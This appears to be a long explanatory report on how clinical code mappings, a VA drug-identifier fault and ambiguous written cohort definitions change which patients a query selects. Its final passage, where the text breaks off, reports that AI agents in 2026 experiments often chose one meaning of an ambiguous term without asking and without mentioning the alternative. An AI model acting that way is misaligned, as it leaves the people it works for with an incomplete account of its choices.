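The worst hand-built set missed 25 of 9,793 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. It missed them because it left out one vague ICD-10-CM code, "Inflammatory polyarthropathy". The concept that code maps to would have brought in too many people with other diseases. The automatic sets erred by up to about 10%, except for the arthritis set with all descendants. Neither automatic rule was reliably better, since adding descendants made one heart failure definition more accurate and the other less accurate.

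Leaving a definition untranslated also causes errors. The original ICD-9-CM lists missed up to 2.2% of patients in the full database because those patients had only the newer codes, so the hand-built translations were more accurate than the originals. Translation also revealed mistakes in the original lists. The list for excluding people with heart failure covered only ICD-9-CM category 428, and the researchers used SNOMED CT's hierarchy to find relevant codes in four other categories that had apparently been left out by mistake.

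### Why the errors were so small

A shared target causes a problem only if the definition includes some of its source codes but not others. Four of the nine definitions had no such conflicts, and the other five had few relative to the number of concepts.

When there was a conflict, patients' other codes often compensated for it, as with diabetic coma. Hripcsak and colleagues expected this before they began. They also suspected that hospitals' most-used codes match best between vocabularies.

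The rest was skilled work, such as deciding which target to drop for attention deficit disorder. The researchers estimate that each concept set took between an hour and two days, including time spent building the standard.

Hripcsak and colleagues also compare their worst result, 0.26%, with other errors in the same kind of data. A 1997 paper reported a 14% error rate in diagnosis codes, and a later one found that clinicians enter about 0.5% of notes in the wrong patient's record. The original definitions had error rates of around 5% when their authors checked them clinically. Mapping adds little error by comparison. Hripcsak and colleagues also describe earlier work by Reich and others, who ran studies of drugs and their side effects before and after translating the diagnoses. The translated definitions selected somewhat different patients, but the studies' results barely changed.

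This is the strongest evidence against alarm over poor matches. It counts people instead of codes, uses definitions that other researchers had validated, and finds tiny errors in a map known to lose meaning. At least for conditions like these, a hospital that wanted more accurate research would gain more from improving its coding than its map.

It's harder to say how far the result extends, because it comes from eight mostly common conditions in one hospital system, and mostly from ICD-9-CM data. The same people built the translated sets and the standard in the same process, so they knew exactly what they were aiming for. They concede that they can't rule out that the few missing patients were the ones who mattered most. The standard also consisted of billing codes, so a patient whose paroxysmal fibrillation had already been billed as plain "atrial fibrillation" would have counted as correctly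 translated.

### Studies with larger errors

Two other studies counted patients and found bigger differences. The first, *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT*, used the records of 500,000 patients of British general practitioners. Its standard was a set of hand-made lists of Read codes. It scored each translated list with F1, a single number that combines precision (*P*, the share of selected patients who belong) with recall (*R*, the share of those who belong that the query finds):

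F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For diabetes, asthma and heart failure, every method scored above 0.93, but a score that high can still hide many missed patients. The simplest diabetes definition, one SNOMED CT concept and its descendants without diabetes in pregnancy, scored 0.936, with a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.880. Nearly everyone it selected belonged, but it missed 12% of the people on the Read list. By the measure Hripcsak and colleagues used, this is an error rate of about 12%, some fifty times their worst hand-built result.

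A broader search of SNOMED CT raised recall to 0.941 and lowered precision to 0.921. One concept, "Diabetes mellitus screening", brought in 1,820 extra patients, some of whom may have tested negative for diabetes. Yet the average age and the share of women in the diabetes groups hardly changed. Across the three diseases, the largest shift in average age was 1.6 years, for asthma. A study that only described these patients would have led to much the same conclusions with any of the lists.

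The results were more mixed when the researchers tested a larger set of conditions and allowed only one branch of SNOMED CT for each. Of the 257 conditions they could express this way, just over half (135) scored above 0.9, and 29 matched the original cohort exactly. The Read lists were also imperfect, so some of the patients counted as errors may have belonged in the cohort.

The second study, *Impact of Terminology Mapping on Population Health Cohorts*, a doctoral thesis by Berkovich (2017), examined the lists that health systems use to choose patients for tests and other care. Berkovich took matched sets of ICD-10 and SNOMED CT codes from a public repository and applied them to 201,713 patients. The reference standard was stricter than billing codes alone because it also used laboratory results, procedures and medications.

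For diabetes, the ICD-10 codes found 82.9% of the patients and the SNOMED CT codes 66.2%, so a programme that used the SNOMED CT list would miss 167 more of every 1,000 people with diabetes than one that used the ICD-10 list. For heart failure, the two lists did not differ significantly. For chronic kidney disease, the ICD-10 codes found 24.2% and the SNOMED CT codes 22.5%. Both lists missed about three-quarters of these patients, presumably because many had abnormal test results but no recorded diagnosis, a problem that a better vocabulary would do almost nothing to fix.

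The diabetes gap is hard to reconcile with an error of 0.03% or 0.08%. One likely reason is that Berkovich used ready-made lists, whereas Hripcsak and colleagues fitted theirs to their own database and checked them code by code. If so, that careful process explains the small errors as much as the map does.

### Direct translation and translation through billing codes

Many American doctors record a diagnosis by picking a phrase from an interface terminology, a large list of terms in clinicians' own language, and the record system attaches an ICD-10-CM billing code to it. One widely used list, from the company Intelligent Medical Objects (IMO), has nearly a million terms. A hospital converting its data to OMOP can map to SNOMED CT either directly from these terms or from the attached billing codes. In Burrows's comparison, the two routes agreed for only about a quarter of diagnoses.

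In *Maximizing EHR Semantic Meaning for Rare Diseases Utilizing a Direct Mapping Strategy*, Philofsky, Mullen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison for 2,100 rare diseases and, as a control, the 200 most frequent terms in their database. When the two routes gave different results, two reviewers chose the one that kept more of the doctor's meaning, without knowing which route had produced it. If the reviewers disagreed, a third person decided.

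| Terms | Both routes agree | Direct route better | Billing-code route better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases (2,100) | 900 (43%) | 1,107 (53%) | 93 (4%) |
| Most frequent terms (200) | 137 (68%) | 46 (23%) | 17 (8%) |

For more than half of the rare diseases, going through the billing code gave a worse result than mapping directly to SNOMED CT. Noonan's syndrome, a genetic disorder, has its own SNOMED CT concept, and direct mapping reaches it. Going through the billing code gives a group of malformation syndromes associated with short stature. Two different heart conditions, mesocardia and Shone syndrome, share a billing code and are both mapped to "Congenital heart disease".

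The direct route also makes mistakes. It maps fructose intolerance to "Intolerance to food", while the billing code leads to the more accurate "Fructose metabolism disorder". For a few terms, such as "glomus tumor", the reviewers found neither result acceptable. They judged how much of a term's meaning survived and preferred the more complete match even if few studies would ever need the extra detail, so the figures are counts of terms rather than of misplaced patients.

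*Preserving the DNA of Clinical Intent* (Sholle, Haines and colleagues, 2025) counted the extra patients found when IMO's own mappings were added to the usual conversion through billing codes. The study used 163,078 distinct diagnosis terms from five years of records at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. The added mappings found more patients for 4,473 ICD-10-CM codes, with an average of 587 extra patients per code. In the most extreme cases, the count rose from almost nothing to thousands, as with "Unspecified disorder of globe", a code for eye problems, which went from 0 patients to 6,922.

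Sholle and colleagues, some of whom work for a private company, present this as better recall, but they did not check whether the extra patients belonged. Four of the five codes that gained most have "unspecified" in their names. A vague code can gain thousands of patients because the new conversion labels people more loosely, even if none were missing before. The study shows that the choice of route can change a cohort enormously, but it does not show which version is right.

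Stroganov and colleagues also got worse results when they translated Read codes into ICD-10 through SNOMED CT instead of directly. Of the direct translations, 31% were imprecise or wrong. Of those through SNOMED CT, 48.2% were imprecise or missing when the matches were checked by hand, and 65.9% when they were automatic.

### How often researchers check their maps

Few people who map medical codes measure how much meaning is lost. For *Mapping Different Versions of the International Classification of Diseases*, Ahmed, Nouredanesh and colleagues searched four databases up to June 2024 and found 25 articles that described how to translate one ICD version into another. All 25 acknowledged that translation loses information. Twelve (48%) took no step to limit the loss, four (16%) relied on a single basic step such as expert review, and nine (36%) combined two or more. About half of the articles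 either left out codes with no equivalent or didn't report how they handled them.

The best way to test such a map is with dual-coded records, in which coders have coded the same case in both versions. These records are expensive to make, and only three of the 25 articles used them. In one of the three, the map's precision and recall were not especially high. Of the target codes the map produced, 80.2% were correct, and it found 70.4% of the codes it should have. These figures come from one article and count codes, so they can't be generalized to other maps. None of the other 24 articles reported comparable figures.

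Another of the articles with dual-coded records calculated comparability factors, which show how many cases of a condition are counted under the new version for every 100 under the old one. They ranged from 16.2 to 118.0. On a chart spanning the switch, the condition with the lowest factor would appear to drop by more than four-fifths with no change in anyone's health. Many researchers look for such jumps instead of using dual-coded records. This check is sensible and takes little work, but it can miss errors that cancel out, when as many patients are wrongly included as wrongly left out.

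Vocabulary updates can change the codes behind a cohort definition even when nobody rewrites the definition. Dymshyts (2024) examined 599 definitions in OHDSI's public library and found that new vocabulary releases had changed the codes behind 343 of them. The releases added 2,665 source codes to the definitions' concept sets and removed 854. Here too, the number of changed codes doesn't show how many patients moved in or out. Berkovich measured patients before and after an update. The SNOMED CT list for diabetes went from finding 66.2% of patients with the condition to 68.3%, and the lists for heart failure and kidney disease performed as before.

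### When the loss is harmless and when it is large

Lost detail does little harm when the definition is broad, the affected code is uncommon within it, and patients have other codes that would select them anyway. Appendicitis and Crohn's disease are examples. Fung and Richesson tested automatic ways of translating ICD-9-CM definitions into ICD-10-CM. They likewise report that one method found enough of the right codes for clinically distinct, homogeneous conditions. All their methods did worse on conditions that combine different kinds of illness.

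A single missing link can hide most of the patients a search should find. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* tested a version of SNOMED CT that didn't mark osteoarthritis of the knee as a kind of arthritis of the knee. A search for knee arthritis and all its descendants, in records on about 7 million Americans, found 47,552 patients. With the link, it would have found 660,907. The same kind of fault under "Cerebellar gait", an unsteady way of walking, made a search miss only 3 of 33,249 patients, so a count of faulty links doesn't show how many patients are missed.

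The effect of wrong links varies as much as that of missing ones. SNOMED CT had placed "Finding of thought content", a neutral heading, beneath "Disturbance in content of thought". A search for the disturbance returned 212,681 people, of whom only 8 belonged there. These faults are in the hierarchy, not in a map, but they affect queries that rely on descendants in the same way.

Rare diseases are at risk for a different reason. The error rate is the number of wrong or missed patients divided by the number of true cases, so a few errors can make it very high when true cases are few. Suppose 20 patients with Noonan's syndrome share a target code with 180 people who have other syndromes. A query that includes the code finds all 20 but adds 180 wrong patients, an error rate of 900%, while a query that leaves it out misses all 20, an error rate of 100%. Losing 20 patients from the type 2 diabetes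 cohort would produce an error of less than 0.02%. Rare diseases are also less likely to have their own billing code, so they are merged with other conditions more often.

Merging subtypes of a common disease can also change a study's findings, even if every selected patient has the disease named in the study's title. Nestor and colleagues cite IgA nephropathy and membranous nephropathy, two kidney diseases with different causes and treatments that can end up under one Phecode. Suppose 30% of people with IgA nephropathy carry a gene variant, compared with 20% of everyone else, including people with membranous nephropathy. If the merged group is half one disease and half the other, 25% of it carries the variant, so the difference from the general population shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients, but merging the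 two diseases only doubles the number, so the study is more likely to miss the link.

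## What happened when wrong drug identifiers reached automatic safety checks?

A researcher who finds a mapping error can correct the concept set and rerun the query. People have less time to catch a mistake when software uses the code to decide whether to warn a doctor about a prescription. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose health service treats more than 9 million veterans, had such an error in its records for almost two and a half years. The fullest account is *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

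### How the checks used the identifiers

In October 2020 VA began replacing its old record system, VistA, with one from Cerner, starting at a hospital in Spokane, Washington. By June 2022, when Oracle bought Cerner, five sites had switched and 166 medical centres still used VistA. Veterans can go to any VA facility, so doctors at the VistA sites needed to know what had been prescribed at the sites that had switched.

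They got this information through the Health Data Repository, a central database. VA gives each drug its own number, the VA Unique Identifier. When a doctor at a new site prescribed a drug, the new system sent the prescription and its identifier to the repository. If the patient later saw a doctor at an older site, VistA fetched the identifiers, compared the new order with the drugs and allergies on record, and warned the doctor about any interactions, duplicate drugs or allergies.

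The error was in Oracle's instructions for composing these messages. When VA's mail-order pharmacy, which fills about 80% of outpatient prescriptions, processed two or more prescriptions together, the new system sent the repository a wrong identifier. Patients still received the right drugs, and the new system's own records were correct, but VistA's checks relied on the repository's incorrect copy.

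A wrong drug identifier can prevent a needed warning or trigger a false one. Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, but the repository holds the identifier of a vitamin. A doctor at an older site orders ibuprofen, which is risky with warfarin because both can cause bleeding. VistA compares ibuprofen with the vitamin and gives no warning. If instead the patient takes the vitamin but the repository holds the identifier of warfarin, the doctor gets a warning about a drug the patient doesn't take. The missing warning is more dangerous, but only the false one gives the doctor a chance to notice the error.

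### The false alert of 31 March 2023

VA found the error because of a false warning. On 31 March 2023, a clinician at an older site ordered a drug for a patient who had previously been treated at a new site, and VistA displayed a warning that it interacted with a drug from the new site. Staff knew that the two drugs do not interact. Later that day, pharmacy specialists and the repository's technical staff found that different drugs had the same identifier.

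VA's leaders learned of the problem that evening. On 4 April, its patient safety centre warned staff that interaction, duplicate and allergy checks were not working as expected. On 7 April, Oracle installed a patch that corrected the identifiers for new prescriptions.

Once somebody investigated, they found the cause in less than a day. But the new system had been sending wrong identifiers since its first site opened in October 2020. Other clinicians may well have seen false warnings in that time and dismissed them, since a doctor who knows a warning is wrong can override it.

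### Why nothing stopped the wrong identifiers

Software can easily reject a code that is missing, badly formed or not on the official list. The wrong identifiers evidently passed any such test. In the case that exposed the error, VistA could look up the number and find an interaction for it, so the number must have belonged to a real drug. A rule to halt at unknown codes would not have helped.

VA's documentation describes the identifiers as "meaningless" numbers, a deliberate choice that makes them easier for software to handle. It also means that nobody can spot a wrong identifier by looking at it, whereas a pharmacist might notice an unexpected drug name in a list.

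The tests before launch did not catch the error either. Oracle followed a test plan from VA's modernisation office that covered whether data travelled from the new system to the repository. Case (2024), in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, told Congress that nobody had verified that the data was accurate for users of the old system.

Checking only that a message arrives intact can't reveal an identifier that was wrong when the message was composed. A better test starts with the drug itself. If *d* is the drug the doctor prescribed, *s*(*d*) is the identifier the new system sends, and *r* is the lookup that VistA performs at the other end, then the test is whether

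*r*(*s*(*d*)) = *d*.

The tester prescribes a drug in the new system, then opens VistA to see whether its safety check uses the same drug. The test also has to resemble normal use. The error occurred only when the mail-order pharmacy processed several prescriptions together, so a tester who sent them one at a time would never have seen it.

VA already had the data for such a comparison in the Joint Longitudinal Viewer, a read-only program that showed staff patients' records from both systems. Neil Evans, who led the modernisation office, testified in February 2024 that the viewer's medication list was accurate. A doctor who opened it could therefore see the right drugs while VistA checked the new order against the wrong ones. Comparing the viewer's list with the drugs VistA used in its checks, for a sample of patients, would probably have exposed the error much sooner. In UK Biobank, the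 codes for the false metabolic disorders were also valid, but the errors stood out when compared with hospital records.

*Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025), the transcript of the hearing where Evans spoke, also includes Oracle's response. Mike Sicilia, an executive vice president, said he did not know why testing had missed the error. He called the tests rigorous but very manual, and said Oracle had since improved them. When a member asked whether VA should pay to fix things that Oracle broke, he answered, "I am not sure that we broke anything here," and pointed to the many systems and connections involved.

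That complexity makes errors more likely, but it is also why the whole route needs testing. Case told the hearing that testing has to run "from start to finish". The inspectors traced the wrong identifiers to Oracle's code and the narrow test plan to VA, so neither organisation could have fully fixed the problem alone.

### How many patients were affected

While investigating the wrong identifiers, VA found other faults in the same connection. Some prescriptions and allergies were missing from the repository, and others were duplicated or incorrect. Drugs a doctor had stopped could still appear as current in VistA. The April patch did not fix these faults. The patient counts for these faults and for the wrong identifiers measure different things.

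| Approximate number of patients | Who they were |
|---|---|
| 120,000 | had wrong identifiers in their mail-order prescription data |
| 67,000 of those 120,000 | had also received care and prescriptions at an older site |
| 190,000 | had any prescription from a new site |
| 126,000 | had any allergy recorded at a new site |
| 68,000 | had both a prescription and an allergy recorded there |
| 250,000 | had either one, and so were "at risk" from all the faults together |

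The last figure, 250,000, comes from adding 190,000 and 126,000 and subtracting the 68,000 patients in both groups, which gives 248,000. VA couldn't tell whose data the other faults had damaged, so it counted everyone whose data they might have damaged. The figure is therefore an upper limit as of September 2023. It includes people who had never visited an older site, but the inspectors' conclusion describes the 250,000 as patients who had received care at an older site.

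The most relevant figure for the wrong identifiers is 67,000, the number of patients who had received prescriptions where VistA ran the checks. But this isn't a count of false or missing warnings, because a wrong identifier matters only if it changes the result of a check.

Missing data affected the one patient whose case the inspectors describe in detail. This veteran had a brain injury that left the body unable to make enough cortisol, an essential hormone, and took prednisone every day to replace it. In spring 2023, four days before the patient was due to enter a residential treatment programme at an older site, a pharmacist there reviewed the available records. They did not include the latest prednisone prescription, which a new site had issued about a month earlier.

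On admission, a nurse practitioner went through the medications again with the patient, who had memory problems and could not explain what some of them were for. The patient's spouse, who normally helped with medication, had not taken part in the pharmacist's review. According to VistA, the prednisone had run out at least three months earlier, so the nurse practitioner did not order it. By the fifth day the patient was anxious, felt faint and was asking for prednisone. The patient eventually found the prescription on a mobile phone. An emergency room supplied the drug, and the patient returned to the programme that evening.

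VistA had also given a false interaction warning during the admission, which the nurse practitioner overrode. The inspectors don't say what caused the warning, and it doesn't explain the missing prednisone. Staff left out the prednisone because its absence from the record looked the same as a completed course. The prescription was visible in the separate viewer, but people had to know to look there.

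### A software defect and an ambiguous button

VistA ran the same check on the wrong identifiers that it would have run on the right ones, which shows what automatic software does with a valid code that has the wrong meaning. The identifiers were wrong but not ambiguous. Everyone agreed which drug each number stood for, and asking the prescribing doctor what the prescription meant would not have exposed the fault. The case is therefore not evidence of how often an AI agent will misunderstand a business term.

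The online shop's email tool would likewise accept a wrong list of inactive customers, because every address on it is real. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the people on the list with the people the manager meant, just as VA needed to compare the drug in VistA with the drug the doctor had prescribed.

Some of the data was missing for a reason closer to underspecification. In its written response, the department says the document defining the connection didn't cover certain events, such as a prescription expiring or a doctor stopping it. Software could follow that document exactly and still leave VistA with an out-of-date list.

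The same inspection found a real ambiguity in a button labelled "complete". Nurses in Columbus, Ohio, used it after reviewing a patient's medications because they thought it marked the review as complete, but it made the medication order inactive without notifying the doctor. The nurses unintentionally cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients.

Both readings of "complete" are reasonable, and whoever designed the button could have said which was right. The hospital retrained its nurses and asked for the button to be disabled for them, but it was still active in August 2023 because VA first had to test whether removing it would affect other work. Misreading the button is a closer parallel to an agent's unstated assumption than the wrong identifiers are, although here people made the mistake.

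### What VA did about the stored errors

Oracle's patch corrected only new prescriptions. The repository still held wrong identifiers from the previous two and a half years. On 29 November 2023, VA's Pharmacy Council reported that it had withdrawn its request for corrected data to replace them. VA prescriptions last at most a year, so the council expected all the affected ones to expire by 7 April 2024.

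Robert Silverman, who chaired the council, explained the decision at the hearing. He said that neither the new system nor the repository had a process for correcting the old data, and that building one would have taken about six months and diverted money and attention from other repairs. By November, the correction would have had little time to help. This is a reasonable argument for not starting in November, but a weaker one for not starting during the previous seven months.

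The new system also did not update the repository when prescriptions expired, so their records stayed active there. VA had to run a separate program that marked records inactive once they were 485 days old, and it planned to keep running the program until 5 August 2024. Some wrong identifiers could therefore have remained available to the checks for almost 16 months after the patch.

Sicilia gave a more favourable account, telling the hearing that Oracle had delivered ten data files between May and November 2023 to correct the database. But two weeks after the hearing, the department said in a written response that data from before the patch still had the wrong identifiers.

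In the meantime, VA asked doctors at the older sites to check for interactions by hand when a patient had been treated at a new site. Doctors had to find the patient's full medication list, which often included 10 to 20 drugs, and check the new prescription against it. VA later reported that every site had acknowledged its safety notice, which shows that the sites received the instructions but not that doctors carried out the checks.

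Evans said that VA had found no case of harm from the faulty interaction checks. But VA OIG reported that the department did not know whether any of the 67,000 patients had been harmed, and that in December 2023 a senior official knew of no comprehensive plan to find out. Without a systematic search, VA's failure to find harm is weak evidence that none occurred. VA had not told patients about the problem, although a draft letter had existed since August 2023. At the hearing, Evans promised to notify them.

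VA OIG has since closed all nine of the report's recommendations as implemented. In November 2024 it closed the recommendation on notifying patients, in February 2025 the one on correcting the data, and in May 2025 the one on reviewing possible harm. The last two of the nine were closed that August. VA OIG closes a recommendation when it accepts the department's action on it, so closure does not mean that the review found no harm.

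Problems elsewhere in the programme remain unresolved. Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) reported that VA had not fully implemented 32 inspector general recommendations as it prepared to resume the rollout in April. In September, Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), said that VA had addressed 4 of GAO's 18 recommendations. *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that VA nevertheless plans to double the rollout in 2027.

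Donovan Smith and Butler report in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion* that on 5 September 2025 VA told doctors and pharmacists not to use another automatic check, a tool for verifying doses, because "users cannot verify which content is correct". VA had first received a report of the problem eight weeks earlier. A spokesman said that neither this nor the other incidents the reporters raised had affected patient care.

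## What do skilled people do with an ambiguous written definition?

The nurses in Columbus had to interpret one word on a button, but anyone who wants to repeat a published study usually has to turn several paragraphs about which patients it included back into a query. *Reproducible variability* (Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues, 2023) tested how far nine teams of specialists would agree when they did this with the same article.

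### One article, nine cohorts

Albogami was also the lead author of that article, which appeared in 2021. It linked a class of diabetes drugs called GLP-1 receptor agonists to fewer flare-ups of chronic lung diseases such as asthma in people who also had type 2 diabetes. Ostropolets and colleagues chose it partly because it described its methods so fully, with lists of codes, a flow chart of how patients were selected and a diagram of the time periods involved.

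Fifty-four people who knew OHDSI's data model and tools worked in teams at a one-day workshop in September 2021. Each team had at least one specialist in health data and one epidemiologist or clinician. The organisers supplied the concept sets, so errors in choosing or translating codes could not explain any disagreement. The teams had to supply only the logic, such as how often a code must appear, in what period and with which other codes.

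With Albogami's help, the organisers also built a reference version, which started from a patient's first prescription for one of the drugs and applied ten criteria. They ran the reference and the nine teams' definitions on the same American insurance database, where the reference selected 6,196 people. On average, a team matched the reference on 4 of the 10 criteria.

Ostropolets lists the size of each team's cohort in her doctoral thesis, *Generating Reliable and Responsive Observational Evidence* (2023), and gives the overlaps in a set of slides, *OHDSI Reproducibility Challenge*. The overlap is the number of people in both the team's cohort and the reference, divided by the number in at least one of them. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

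| Team | People in cohort | Overlap with reference | Reference patients found (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43,641 | 12.8% | 5,700 |
| 2 | 18,701 | 15.3% | 3,300 |
| 3 | 11,260 | 16.1% | 2,400 |
| 4 | 8,417 | 0.8% | 100 |
| 5 | 3,126 | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 2,159 | 15.3% | 1,100 |
| 7 | 63,619 | 9.4% | 6,000 |
| 8 | 12,618 | 35.4% | 4,900 |
| 9 | 31,253 | 17.2% | 5,500 |

Even Team 8, which had the best overlap with the reference cohort, missed about a fifth of its patients and included about 7,700 other people. Team 7 found nearly everyone in the reference cohort but also included more than 57,000 others. Team 4 came closest to the right total, yet only about 100 of its 8,417 people were in the reference cohort. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that a query has found the right people. Checking the age distribution would not have exposed the errors either, because it looked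 similar in every cohort.

All nine teams handled pregnancy differently from the reference. The database holds only dated codes, not the start and end of a pregnancy, so each team had to choose how many days around the prescription to search. These differences hardly mattered, because the reference's pregnancy criterion ruled out less than 1% of the people who started the drugs. Four teams deviated more seriously by leaving out the requirement that patients also take another diabetes drug, which only 56% of new users met. Those teams may have thought the requirement unnecessary because doctors normally add these drugs to an existing treatment, or they may have overlooked it because they had other cohorts to build in the same eight hours.

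The criterion "no prior use" of DPP-4 inhibitors, a related class of drugs, was more clearly ambiguous. Four teams looked back one year, as the reference did, three searched the patient's whole history, and two left the criterion out.

### The criterion on visits

The teams disagreed most about how a patient's record should show both diseases. Albogami's article required "at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters with T2D and CLRD" (type 2 diabetes and chronic lower respiratory disease) in the year before the drug. Either a diagnosis or a dispensed medicine could count as evidence of a disease. The wording is easy to misstate. Ostropolets and colleagues swap the numbers when they summarise it elsewhere in their paper, giving one outpatient or two inpatient encounters.

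A reader of the definition has to decide whether both diseases must appear at the same visit, and whether a dispensed medicine counts without a visit. Team 6 required evidence of both diabetes and lung disease during one hospital stay or at each of two outpatient visits. Team 7 checked the two diseases separately. For each, it accepted a hospital stay with the diagnosis, two outpatient visits with the diagnosis, or a single dispensed medicine without a visit.

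Elena, an invented patient, has diabetes and asthma. In the year before she starts the new drug, she goes to a diabetes clinic in February and August and to a lung clinic in April and October. Each clinic records only the disease it treats. Team 7 includes her because she has two outpatient diagnoses of each disease, and the reference also includes her. Team 6 excludes her because no single visit shows both diseases.

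Now suppose Elena never had asthma, and her only lung care was an inhaler her doctor once prescribed for a bad cough. If that inhaler is on the list of lung drugs, Team 7 still includes her, but the reference does not, because it counts a lung drug only if the patient also has a lung diagnosis.

Team 6 ended up with the smallest cohort and Team 7 with the largest. Other choices also affected the totals, but the thesis contains good evidence that the visits criterion mattered a great deal. Only 14.5% of Team 7's patients had a record of asthma in the previous year and 4.8% had one of chronic obstructive lung disease, compared with 63.9% and 22.8% in the reference cohort. The study was about people with lung disease, but at least four in five of Team 7's patients had neither diagnosis on record.

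No team reproduced the lung half of the criterion as Albogami meant it, and it is hard to see how they could have. The reference accepts a single diabetes diagnosis from any kind of visit, but a careful reader would have had no reason to guess that it was looser than the published sentence.

The reference is itself a reconstruction, and its patients differed somewhat from those in the published study. Ostropolets and colleagues attribute this partly to different extracts of the database. So a team that departed from the reference did not necessarily misread the article. But the teams also disagreed with one another, with a median overlap of 10% between pairs of teams.

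Some disagreements had causes other than the meaning of the text. Team 5's written criteria for the two diseases were much like Team 7's, so its cohort should have shared many people with the reference, but it shared none. A mistake in building the query seems a likelier explanation than an unusual reading.

### Confident teams that could not ask

According to Ostropolets, all nine teams were confident that they had translated the article's logic into a cohort definition, including Team 8, with an overlap of 35.4%, and Team 5, with none. Since every team was confident, confidence couldn't help anyone decide which definition to trust. The teams also had little to make them doubt their definitions, because the organisers ran them on the insurance data only after the teams had finished.

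The original lead author could have settled the teams' questions, but they weren't allowed to consult him. OHDSI's announcement said that he was collaborating on the workshop, but that the teams would use only the published article and its supplement. The experiment therefore measured what happens when skilled people have to choose a meaning on their own. It can't show how much better they would have done if they could have asked him. Some teams might not have asked, because they might have seen only one way to read "with T2D and CLRD".

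### Why 150 other reproductions came closer

Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022) got more encouraging results in *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, when they reproduced 150 published studies from the same databases the original researchers used, without looking at the original results. The median ratio of original to reproduced cohort size was 0.9. In 21% of the studies, however, the reproduced cohort was less than half or more than twice the size of the original. Six of the nine workshop teams missed by that much.

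Clearer writing doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues examined the reporting in 250 articles, including the 150 they reproduced, and found that all but 3 required assumptions in at least one main category, such as who was eligible or how long patients counted as taking a drug. Only 8% had a design diagram, whereas Albogami's article had one.

Wang and colleagues' way of working probably helped. They spent three years on the project and drew up default assumptions for details that articles often leave out. At least two research staff worked on each study, and a faculty member reviewed the staff's proposed assumptions. The workshop teams had one day and no common defaults. A default will often be right if the original researchers followed the same convention, even if they never wrote it down.

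Defaults also make a group more consistent, which can hide how much room for interpretation an article leaves. Wang and colleagues reproduced each study once, so their results don't show how much another group's reproduction would have differed. The workshop produced nine readings of one article, which may be harder to interpret than most. The two projects also measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared the sizes of cohorts, not the people in them, and by that measure Team 4 would have counted as reasonably close.

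Careful work could not resolve every ambiguous definition. One breast cancer study reported a "modified" score for patients' other illnesses without explaining the modification, and 97% of its patients scored 0. When Wang and colleagues used the standard score, only 12% scored 0, because that score counts cancer itself. They later guessed that the original researchers had left cancer out, which raised the figure to 74%, still short of the original 97%.

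According to its article, a study of bleeding in patients with atrial fibrillation counted a bleed only if it was the main diagnosis of a hospital stay, but the validation study it cited accepted the diagnosis in any position. Wang and colleagues tried both readings. The original hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 0.6 times their result under one reading and 1.4 times under the other. Neither reading reproduced the study, so the original researchers may have done something else.

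After finishing their own attempts, Wang and colleagues contacted the research teams behind all 150 studies. Just over half replied. Only 26 teams, about one in six of those contacted, gave helpful clarifications or were comfortable with the assumptions. Another 26 answered some of the questions. The rest of those who replied did not address the assumptions or declined to discuss the study.

Differences in cohort size usually did not overturn a study's findings. In studies that compared treatments, the median ratio of the original effect to the reproduced one was 1.0. Half of the ratios were between 0.9 and 1.1, and the full range was 0.3 to 2.1. Results were about as close when the cohort sizes differed a lot as when they differed a little. This makes sense if the same loose criterion adds extra patients to both treatment groups, because part of the error then cancels out. The error doesn't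 cancel when a clinic uses a cohort as a list of people to invite for a test. Ostropolets and colleagues did not recalculate the effect of the diabetes drugs, so their experiment can't show whether any team would have reached a different medical conclusion.

### What executable definitions fix

Ostropolets and colleagues conclude that researchers should be required to share the code that selects their patients. ATLAS, the OHDSI program the teams used, can export a cohort definition as code that runs on any database in the OMOP format, so a second researcher can run the definition without interpreting a sentence about visits. The paper recommends treating this code as the definitive record of what the researchers computed, with a written description alongside it. Software can generate a description from the code, but nobody can reliably do the reverse.

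The workshop didn't test this remedy, because all nine teams worked from prose. A randomised experiment in social science comes closer to doing so. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) asked 85 teams to recalculate the results of a study on immigration and support for social policy. They gave 39 teams the article and its code, and 46 only a description of the methods and findings. Of the teams with the code, 61.5% matched at least 95% of the results to within 1%, compared with 6.5% of the teams without it. The description also left out details that were in the article, so the code does not account for the whole gap.

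Some choices appeared only in the code. For example, the original researchers had classed people who help in a family business as part-time workers, while some teams classed them as unemployed or outside the labour force. Teams that had the code still made errors, partly because they wrote their own version instead of running the original. Statistical skill didn't predict which teams succeeded, but teams that found the task harder tended to do worse. Asking people how difficult they found a definition may therefore be more informative than asking whether they are confident.

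Sharing code lets others repeat a choice, but it does not show that the choice was the intended one. All nine workshop definitions were executable. Anyone who runs Team 7's definition on the same data will get the same 63,619 people, most of whom have no recorded asthma or chronic obstructive lung disease. OHDSI's textbook chapter *Clinical Validity* distinguishes the clinical state that researchers want to study from the algorithm they write to find it.

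It is hard to tell what an author intended by reading the code. Selecting a cohort can take thousands of lines, and Wang and colleagues warn that even experienced programmers struggle to pick out the scientific decisions in them. A joint task force of two research societies, quoted in OHDSI's announcement, therefore wanted a clear description in ordinary language even when researchers share their code. A reader who has both can at least notice when the description and the code differ. To find out which is right, someone still has to ask a person who knows the intent, but the question can be simple. Albogami could have told the teams whether both diseases had to appear at the same visit by saying whether Elena belonged in the cohort.

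## What do AI agents do when a term is ambiguous or undefined?

The nine workshop teams couldn't ask Albogami what his article meant, but an AI agent can usually ask whoever gave it the task. In experiments from 2026, agents often picked one meaning and carried on instead of asking, and in many cases didn't mention that there was another.

### How a silent assumption forms

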